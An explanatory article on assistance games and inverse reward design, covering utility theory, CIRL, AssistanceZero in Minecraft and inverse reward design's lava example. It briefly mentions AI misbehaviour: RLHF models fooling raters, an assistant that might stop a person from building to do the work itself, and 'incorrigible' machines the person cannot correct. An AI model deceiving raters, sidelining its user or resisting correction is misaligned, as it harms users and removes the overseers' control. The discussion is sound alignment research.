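# Assistance games and inverse reward design: does assuming a human utility function only move the normative problem?

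## What does it mean to say that a person has a utility function?

Assistance games and inverse reward design are two methods from artificial intelligence research for building a machine that must infer its own objective. In an assistance game, the machine infers the objective from what a person does, while in inverse reward design it infers the objective from a scoring rule that a designer wrote. Both methods assume that the person has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers more. Critics object that this assumption is already a judgement about what machines ought to help people achieve, and that making it moves the question of values without answering it.

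The question is difficult largely because economists, philosophers and computer scientists do not all mean the same thing when they say that a person has a utility function. Some are describing how she behaves, some how she ought to choose, and some what is good for her. They all use the same mathematics, so it comes first.

### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Assigning 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to water reproduces her ranking, but so does assigning 100, 2 and 1. This kind of utility is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers matters. Similarly, topaz scores 8 and talc 1 on the scale of mineral hardness because topaz scratches talc, but the scores don't mean that topaz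 is eight times as hard.

For a finite set of options, a person has an ordinal utility function exactly when her preferences satisfy two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Ana can easily say whether she prefers coffee or tea, or that she doesn't mind which, but she may have no ranking between a career and a friendship. Transitivity means that if she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, she also prefers coffee to water.

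The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana's preferences ran in a circle, so that she also preferred water to coffee. Starting with a glass of water, she would pay a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for water. She would end up with water again and three pennies poorer, even though she wanted to make each swap.

Ordinal utilities are too weak for choices under risk. The standard rule for these choices is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands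 is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rule favors taking it. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the rule favors leaving it. For expected utility to give stable advice, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must also be meaningful, and utilities with meaningful gaps are called cardinal.

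Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, suggested measuring such a gap with lotteries. We set the utility of water at 0 and coffee at 1. We then offer Ana a choice between a guaranteed cup of tea and a gamble that yields coffee with some probability and water otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of coffee is three quarters, tea has a utility of 0.75, three quarters of the way from water to coffee.

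The method needs two further axioms, both about lotteries. Continuity requires that whenever one option lies between two others in a person's ranking, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good to her as the middle one, as in the three-quarters gamble. People who would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a small chance of death for ten dollars, though some of them object to continuity by saying they would never accept such a risk. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change their order. If Ana prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers "coffee on heads, water on tails" to "tea on heads, water on tails", because the two gambles differ only on heads.

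Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

Ana's preferences fix the numbers only up to a zero point and a unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zero points and units to describe the same temperatures. Her scale could also run from 1 for water to 5 for coffee, which would put tea at 4. In symbols, if *u* represents her preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. So no outcome has a utility in isolation. Nor can anyone compare Ana's numbers with another person's, because the axioms provide no common unit.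 Her colleague Ben may share her ranking and even her point of indifference at three quarters, although coffee delights her and he only dislikes it less than the other drinks.

### Rewards, and the reverse problem

A machine that acts over many steps needs a way to value whole courses of events. Computer scientists usually set up the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step based on the state and the action. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The utility of a whole course of events is the sum of its rewards. Most versions also include a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

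Ana is at her desk and can either drink tea now, for a reward of 5, or walk two minutes to a café for coffee. Each minute of walking has a reward of −1, and the coffee has a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the walk is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, so she should go. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, so she should stay and drink the tea. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "walk until you reach the café, then order". In reinforcement learning, a machine searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

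All this assumes that somebody can write the reward function, and for many tasks nobody can. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving, where a good driver trades off many considerations at once and it may be difficult to write down exactly how. They proposed learning from an expert instead, assuming that she is trying to maximise some weighted sum of known features of the road.

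Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had reversed the problem in this way in 2000. Reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward function, but in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* Ng and Russell took optimal behaviour as given and looked for the reward function behind it. They saw that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits Ana's walk to the café but explains nothing about it. As a rule of thumb, they chose the reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

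A more cautious response is to assign a probability to each of many candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from prior beliefs about the reward and revise them with every action the expert takes. An observer can do this only by knowing how probable each action would be under each candidate reward, which requires a rationality model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what she does. Perfect rationality is a poor choice of model, because a single mistake by the expert would permanently rule out the true reward.

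The most common choice in its place is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in physics. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her purposes. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the best option approaches one. For values in between, she is more likely to choose better options, and she is more likely to choose a worse option when it is only slightly worse. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a probabilistic model of this family to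 real driving and navigation, where the records are noisy and people do not drive optimally.

One update shows the whole machinery. An observer knows that Ana either likes coffee better than tea by 1 unit of utility or likes it less by 1 unit, and he thinks the two equally probable. He sets β at 1. If Ana likes coffee better, the formula gives her a probability of e / (e + 1) of choosing it, about 73%, where e is roughly 2.718. If she likes it less, the probability is about 27%. He sees her choose coffee. By Bayes' rule he weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the choice:

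P(likes coffee better | one coffee) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further coffee multiplies the odds by e, provided her choices are independent given her tastes. After three coffees the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so the observer is about 95% sure.

Much of that confidence comes from β, which he chose himself. If he had set β at 3, a single coffee would have raised his confidence from 50% to 95%, but with β at 0.1 it would have raised it only to about 52%. Ana's behaviour is the same in every case, and only his assumption about how closely her choices track her wants changes. He also cannot separate β from the unit of utility, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

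### Three meanings of one phrase

On the most modest reading, the observer is 95% sure that Ana behaves as if she were maximising a function that ranks coffee above tea, give or take some noise. The function summarises her choices, and he can use it to predict what she will order tomorrow. Economists who work with revealed preference, the view that preferences just are patterns of choice, understand utility in this sense. Completeness then follows almost automatically, because a person who has to choose always chooses something.

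A utility function that summarises a person's preferences need not correspond to anything in her head. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern lets a theorist represent her as an expected-utility maximiser, but several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorist can also represent the same person as someone who fails to maximise expected utility and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Something beyond her preferences has to determine which description is right.

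"She has a utility function" can also express a standard of rational choice. The four axioms then state what her preferences ought to be like, whatever they actually are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", meaning the rationality of choosing means to ends a person already has. The theory faces serious objections, and the best known shows how much this standard differs from a summary of her actual preferences.

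In 1953 Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices, one version of which uses a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so by independence their preference should not change. No utility function over sums of money fits both preferences. If such a function is meant to summarize a person's choices, these people don't have one, but if it is meant as a standard for choices, people can still disagree about whether the choosers have made a mistake or independence is too strict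 a requirement.

The axioms constrain only how a person's preferences relate to one another, so someone who fully satisfies them could want anything. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a minimal account of rationality.

In the oldest sense of the term, a person's utility function represents what is good for her. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used utility as a measure of pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it to represent preferences, and what a person prefers can differ greatly from what is good for her. A mother may prefer to die so that her child can live. The outcome in which she dies then has the higher utility in the preference sense, but it doesn't follow that dying is good for her. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen suggested that one ranking per person is too few. He proposed one for her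 narrow self-interest, another that includes her sympathy for other people, and a third for commitments that may go against her interests altogether.

*Expected utility* (2002) recounts that Leonard Savage, who extended the theorem to cases without given probabilities, warned in 1954 against confusing the new utility function with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. Peter Wakker later called the use of such functions in welfare theory "disputable". For example, Ana's utility of 0.75 for tea came from her attitude to gambles between coffee and water. We would need a further argument to show that tea gives her three quarters of the benefit of coffee, with water as the baseline.

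The further argument matters because of a point David Hume made in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He remarked that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, and never explain how the second follow from the first. Philosophers have since turned this remark into a principle, called the is-ought gap, that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be.

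Suppose a machine has watched Ana choose coffee on three mornings. Her choices fit a utility function that ranks coffee above tea, but this fact alone does not imply that the machine ought to bring her coffee. That conclusion also needs a normative assumption, a premise about what to promote, perhaps that a machine ought to bring about whatever a person's choices rank highest. No amount of watching Ana could establish that premise. It may well be a good one, but if Ana is trying to give up caffeine and keeps failing, a function that summarizes her choices still ranks coffee first, while a function that measures what is good for her may have to rank tea first. The standard of rational choice does not decide between them, since a consistent person could have either ranking.

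A writer who uses "utility" in both the second statement and the third can move from one to the other without noticing the missing premise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues guard against this by splitting what they call the preferentist approach to AI into separate theses, each needing its own defence: that people's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that a machine should satisfy its user's preferences. In the relocation argument, critics of assistance games and inverse reward design charge that assuming a human utility function appears to assert only the first of these theses but also assumes the third.

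## How does an assistance game estimate what a person wants?

The rules of an assistance game include the premise that a machine should promote what a person prefers. The person has a reward function, and that function also determines the machine's score.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game its standard form and its other name, usually shortened to CIRL. One of the two faults it identifies in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is that the machine adopts the reward function it infers as its own. If Ana wants coffee, such a machine would get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to her. CIRL avoids this by giving the machine the goal of maximising Ana's reward from the start.

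The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning treats Ana as an expert working alone. Watching an expert make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. It is better if the teacher stops to point out the spare coffee and explain what to do about a pot left on the hotplate, and if the pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

### The rules of the game

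CIRL is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a machine. Each has a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. The game includes a set Θ of possible reward parameters. For a given θ in Θ, the reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) assigns a number to each combination of state *s*, human action a_H and machine action a_R. The game also specifies a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.

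The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. Only Ana observes θ, but both players know how probable each value was. (Two assumptions of the game are that θ never changes and that Ana knows its value.) At every step, both players see the state, choose actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the machine's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so the machine cannot work out θ from the rewards it receives.

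Because Ana and the machine share a reward, she has a reason to teach it. Her total includes the reward from everything the machine does later, so she can gain overall from an action that earns her a little less now but improves the machine's later choices. The machine has a reason to learn because its own total depends on a number it cannot see. Neither needs a separate bonus for teaching or learning. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues had already modelled a helper that did not know the goal it was meant to serve, but they treated the person as part of the environment. CIRL treats the person as a player, so it can represent her reasons for showing the machine something.

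### Why a belief about θ is enough

An optimal policy pair gives Ana and the machine one policy each, chosen together to maximize their expected total reward. Finding such a pair is extremely hard when both players have private information, because each must allow for everything the other might have seen. General algorithms for the problem take doubly exponential time.

In an assistance game, the only information hidden from the machine is θ, which Ana learns at the start. This allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives Ana a table that lists an action for every possible value of θ. Ana takes the action listed for her value. The coordinator sees what she does and updates the probability of each possible value.

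The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The hidden state combines the world state with θ, so 100 world states and 10 candidate values of θ make 1,000 hidden states. For any policy pair in the game, some policy for the coordinator earns the same total reward, according to the paper's first theorem.

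Therefore, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each value of θ. The machine does not need to store the rest of the history. If Ana drank coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, those choices matter for future rewards only through what they reveal about θ, which the belief already includes.

The coordinator's problem is still large. If Ana has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tables to choose from at every step, and each further value of θ triples the number. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) derives a faster calculation by using the fact that the human has full information, but planning over all the beliefs a machine might hold is still too slow for most practical problems.

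### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked through a game small enough to solve by hand. Ana and a machine make office supplies, and each has one turn. Writing the number of paperclips first and staples second, Ana can make (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0). The machine then makes (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0). The reward is

θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start. At θ = 0.2, a paperclip is worth 0.2 and a staple 0.8.

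The machine moves last and has nothing more to learn, so it should pick the action with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is linear in θ, an action's expected reward equals its reward at the mean of the machine's belief about θ. If that mean is *m*, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − *m*), fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 90*m*. The machine should make only staples when *m* is below 4/9, only paperclips when *m* is above 5/9, and fifty of each in between.

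Suppose Ana makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise, and the machine's model of her includes this rule. After she makes two staples, the machine's probability distribution for θ is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for ninety paperclips, so the machine makes ninety staples.

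Ana might instead ignore the machine and make whatever earns most on her own turn. Two staples earn 2(1 − θ), one of each earns 1 and two paperclips earn 2θ. She would make two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above, and would choose one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert. If Ana makes two staples, a machine that assumes she is acting this way will make ninety more, because the mean of θ is then 1/4. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 1/2 and makes fifty of each.

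Acting naturally in this way can leave Ana a good deal worse off. At θ = 0.49, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the machine's ninety staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her own turn is worth only 1, but the machine's fifty of each add 50, for a total of 51.

For any θ below 1/2, making one of each instead of two staples costs her 2(1 − θ) − 1 = 1 − 2θ at once. The machine's switch from ninety staples to the mixture gains her 50 − 90(1 − θ) = 90θ − 40 later. She should be indifferent when the two are equal:

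1 − 2θ = 90θ − 40

92θ = 41

θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between the two thresholds, Ana's best choice is to make one of each, even though the natural choice almost everywhere in that range is two of the same item. The machine's best responses also stay the same. If Ana makes two staples, the machine can now infer that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so its best response is still to make ninety staples.

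The paper's third theorem is that, in some games, expert behaviour is not a person's best reply to a machine that expects it. The theorem doesn't specify how much a better reply would gain. In this game the average gain is small, with the total rising from 69 to about 69.3 over all values of θ, because only about 11% of values fall between the thresholds.

The example also shows how much the machine's conclusion depends on what it assumes about Ana. If she makes one of each, the machine concludes that θ is exactly 1/2 if it assumes she is acting alone, between 0.446 and 0.554 if it assumes she is teaching, and between 1/3 and 2/3 if it assumes she is following the first policy. Corollaries about how the machine should act on its belief don't determine which of these beliefs it should hold.

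### Demonstrations on a grid

To test teaching on a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a two-dimensional grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time while the learning algorithm observed. The algorithm then took over from a random position. Each reward function was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features of the map, and the researchers sampled 500 sets of weights at random.

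The machine used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward weights from a simulated person's demonstration, which was either expert or instructive. The instructive demonstration balanced the reward along the path against how closely the path's features matched those the machine would expect to see under the true weights. In the researchers' illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the machine learned little beyond that spot's location. The instructive path visited both areas of high reward.

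Instructive demonstrations produced better results on all three of the researchers' measures. The first was regret, the difference between the reward a machine could collect if it knew the true weights and the reward this machine collected. The second compared the inferred weights with the true weights, and the third compared the paths that each set of weights implied. On the second and third measures, the advantage of instruction was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took to mean that 3 features are easier to teach.

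They also varied how rational the machine assumed the person to be, which β represented in the example of Ana's coffee. When the machine assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. When it assumed perfect behaviour, many sets of weights predicted the same path, so the person had no way to signal which was right. Regret was lowest when the assumed rationality was between these extremes. No people took part in these experiments, and the instructive demonstrator knew exactly which algorithm it was teaching, so the results show how much good teaching helps but not whether people would teach that well.

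### Reading an action as a signal

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved the game using models of how people reason about one another. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what they convey, and a pragmatic machine interprets the actions with that in mind. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games in which this mutual reasoning is enough to identify the person's goal after a single action.

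In one example, Ana and a machine have already stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and Ana goes first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

Suppose the machine assumes that Ana acts as if alone. If she wants the wide shape she must place her block at the side, but if she wants the tall one, either position is equally good and she will choose the side half the time. Let *b* be the machine's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. After seeing her place a block at the side, it assigns the wide shape a probability of

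b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If *b* is 1/4, this comes to 0.4. The machine still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. If Ana placed a block on top herself, her situation would be worse, because the machine would then assign the tall shape a probability of 1. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, Ana cannot get the wide shape built, whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac then call the machine incorrigible, because the person cannot correct it, just as she could not correct a machine that ignored its off switch.

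Ana can break the tie by thinking ahead. If she wants the tall shape, placing a block on top removes all doubt about her goal, while placing it at the side leaves some. If the machine makes occasional mistakes (noisy rationality with β = 1) and *b* is 1/4, Ana can expect a joint reward of 1.76 from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side, so she starts on top. A pragmatic machine that follows this reasoning takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, however improbable that shape was at first. In the limit of perfect rationality, it becomes certain after one action.

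Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses no reward by signalling. The proof doesn't cover the paperclips and staples game, because Ana has three actions for a continuous range of goals and must give up some reward to signal. They also leave games in which one action fits several goals to later work.

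The theorem assumes that the person chooses her actions to signal what she wants. If *b* is again 1/4 and Ana doesn't think about the machine at all, the pragmatic machine will misread her half the times she wants the tall shape, and will build the right structure 62.5% of the time. The machine that takes her actions at face value always builds the tall shape and is right 75% of the time. If Ana does signal, the pragmatic machine is always right and the other is still right only 75% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the worry about people who don't signal, but reply that a pragmatic machine is more responsive to the person, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so leaves her more control over the outcome. This defence is reasonable if the person knows how the machine will read her, but it is weak for a newcomer who puts her first block down at random.

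People and machines might also learn a shared code through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game repeated over many rounds, in which θ may change between rounds along a sequence fixed in advance. They gave efficient learning procedures for both players whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger fraction, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are false. The human in their model follows a prescribed algorithm, and the machine sees the reward after every round, so the results concern the limits of computation and don't predict how people would behave.

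### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, with ten block types including air. The plan of the house is θ, which the person can see but the assistant can't. Every block that either player places or removes scores +1 if it brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

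Proponents present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Under RLHF, a response that fools the rater scores as well as a good one, and a model trained to produce a single well-rated response has little reason to ask a question first. In an assistance game, the person is a player with her own goal, and the machine's score depends on that goal rather than on her approval.

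Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed model of the human player and trained an assistant to respond to it as well as possible. When they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard trial-and-error algorithm, the assistant built 0% of the house. It learned to do almost nothing because most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong. Several adjustments raised the figure to 7%. One of them rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because an assistant might then stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

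The AssistanceZero algorithm separates estimating the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible continuations. This search requires predicting what will happen next and how good it will be, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs: which action to take, how much future reward to expect, what the person will do next, and which block the plan has at each location. The search uses the predicted human actions to simulate play and averages the reward over the predicted plans.

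The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house when working with the same simulated player on which PPO failed. The player's own actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models with what they did. The model that approximated noisy rationality predicted people's actions worst. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation of the recordings with planning towards the goal, and it finished 26% in the same time.

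They compared three kinds of assistant, using this model as the simulated player. The first had learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, much as code-completion tools predict a programmer's next lines. The second was further trained to imitate an expert human assistant, as in the supervised fine-tuning that precedes RLHF.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by simulated person | Share built by assistant |
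|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, without being told which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, the fine-tuned assistant's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

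The study shows that a large assistance game is solvable and that the resulting assistant helps real people. It doesn't show that the method beats RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues ran no full comparison because they judged that raters would struggle to compare single moves, such as a step left and a step up. The experimenters also gave each participant a plan and counted blocks against it, so there was no doubt about whether the person had a reward function. For an assistant that does everyday work, somebody would have to decide which goals to train on and what counts as achieving them. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using a large collection of written task descriptions, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task.

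### Language models and a doubt about learned systems

A machine that can ask questions has to decide when to ask them. In the office-supplies game, a machine that has no information about θ does best to make fifty of each, for a reward of 50. If it could first ask Ana for the exact value, its expected reward would rise by about 17.8, to 67.8, so it should ask if the question would reduce its reward by less than 17.8. A machine certain that θ is 1/2 would also make fifty of each, but it would gain nothing by asking.

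*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to language models. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a short list of weighted hypotheses, written in ordinary language, about what the user wants. It simulates the user's likely answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking.

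In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. However, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and the users were also simulated.

Rohin Shah, first author on a 2020 paper about the benefits of assistance games, thinks highly of the framework but doubts that it suits AI systems built by scaling up deep learning. He describes deep learning as a search over programs for one that performs well in training, with the intelligence lying in the program it finds. For assistance games to make such a system safe, that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by watching them. But training constrains only the program's behaviour on the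 training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, but only some reason as the game requires, and developers have no way to select those. Shah would be keener on assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

AssistanceZero gives his doubt some support. Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the tree search after training and let the network choose actions directly, and the assistant did just as well. The network had learned whatever the search contributed, in a form that nobody designed. Tests on unfamiliar houses show that the assistant remains helpful there, but they can't establish that it would remain uncertain in the right way in a very different setting.

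General ability doesn't seem to produce assistance-like reasoning by itself, either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ordinary reasoning models ambiguous questions, the models asked for very little clarification, and for even less when set to reason at greater length. REVOIR keeps the hypotheses and the comparison that determines whether to ask outside the model, where a developer can inspect them. But a language model still proposes the hypotheses, weighs them and predicts the user's answers, so Shah's doubt applies to the numbers being compared.

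## What does inverse reward design infer from a reward that someone wrote down?

In an assistance game, a machine learns what a person wants from what they do. Many machines instead follow a reward function exactly as someone has coded it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what its designer wants. The reward the designer wrote is the proxy reward, and the one they intended is the true reward.

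Suppose Ana is programming a robot to cross open ground to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass, and checks that the robot drives sensibly on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then operates somewhere that also has lava. Her reward function assigns lava a number, but only by accident. If that number is zero, a robot that maximises the written reward may drive straight across the lava.

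Inverse reward design interprets the proxy in the setting Ana wrote it for. Good driving on her maps is evidence that her weights on dirt and grass are about right. Any weight on lava would have produced the same driving, so the driving is no evidence about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand each other in conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

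### From the proxy back to the true reward

The method describes a path by its features, such as how many squares of dirt and grass it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature, and a path's reward is the weighted sum. Let w̃ stand for the proxy weights, w* for the true weights and M̃ for the training environment, meaning the maps Ana had in mind. The probability that she writes a particular proxy is

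P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the paths that w̃ produces in M̃)

Inverse reward design assumes that Ana is noisily rational when she writes a reward. She is more likely to write a proxy if it produces better behaviour on the training maps, judged by the true reward. The number β measures how good she is at choosing such proxies.

Bayes' rule turns the formula round, giving the probability of each candidate *w* for the true weights once the robot has seen the proxy:

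P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the paths the proxy produces in training, and w·φ̃ is the average reward those paths would earn if *w* were the true weights. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Ana could have written.

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. Each dirt square costs 1. The robot doesn't know whether a grass square costs 1 or 2, and initially considers both equally likely. Ana writes a reward that sends it along the dirt. With β at 1, she would do this with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), about 0.88, if grass costs 2, and e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), about 0.12, if grass costs 1. The robot should now be 88% sure that grass costs 2.

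Suppose it also starts with three equally probable weights for lava: −5, 0 and +5. Neither training route crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect either route's value, and all three weights keep a probability of one third.

The same would happen if Ana had thought about lava and typed −5 on purpose. The formula uses her proxy only through the behaviour it produces in training, so it gives a deliberate −5 that she never tested no more weight than an accidental zero. This is reasonable if nobody thought about the number but a poor reading if somebody did, and the robot can't tell from the proxy which is the case.

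### Why the calculation is hard

Z(w) had only two terms in the example, but in general it has one for every reward function Ana could have written, often infinitely many. Computing each term means solving a separate planning problem to find out how the robot would behave under that reward. The robot still needs Z(w), because dividing by it cancels any points that a candidate adds equally to every route. Without it, with β at 1, a candidate that gave every route ten extra points would look e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more probable, although those points give Ana no reason to prefer one proxy to another.

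Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the exponential over a random sample of possible proxies. The other sums over the paths the robot could take, which gives the formula of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In effect, the second method works out how the robot would drive on the training map under the proxy, then infers Ana's reward as if she had demonstrated that driving β times. The more reliable a designer she is assumed to be, the larger β is.

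### Across the lava or round it

The robot now has to use its beliefs on a new map. The straight route to the target crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the way round crosses six squares of dirt. Leaving out the reward for arriving, which is the same either way, the routes are worth:

| Lava weight | Straight across | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| +5 | 2 | −6 |
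| Average | −3 | −6 |
| Worst case | −8 | −6 |

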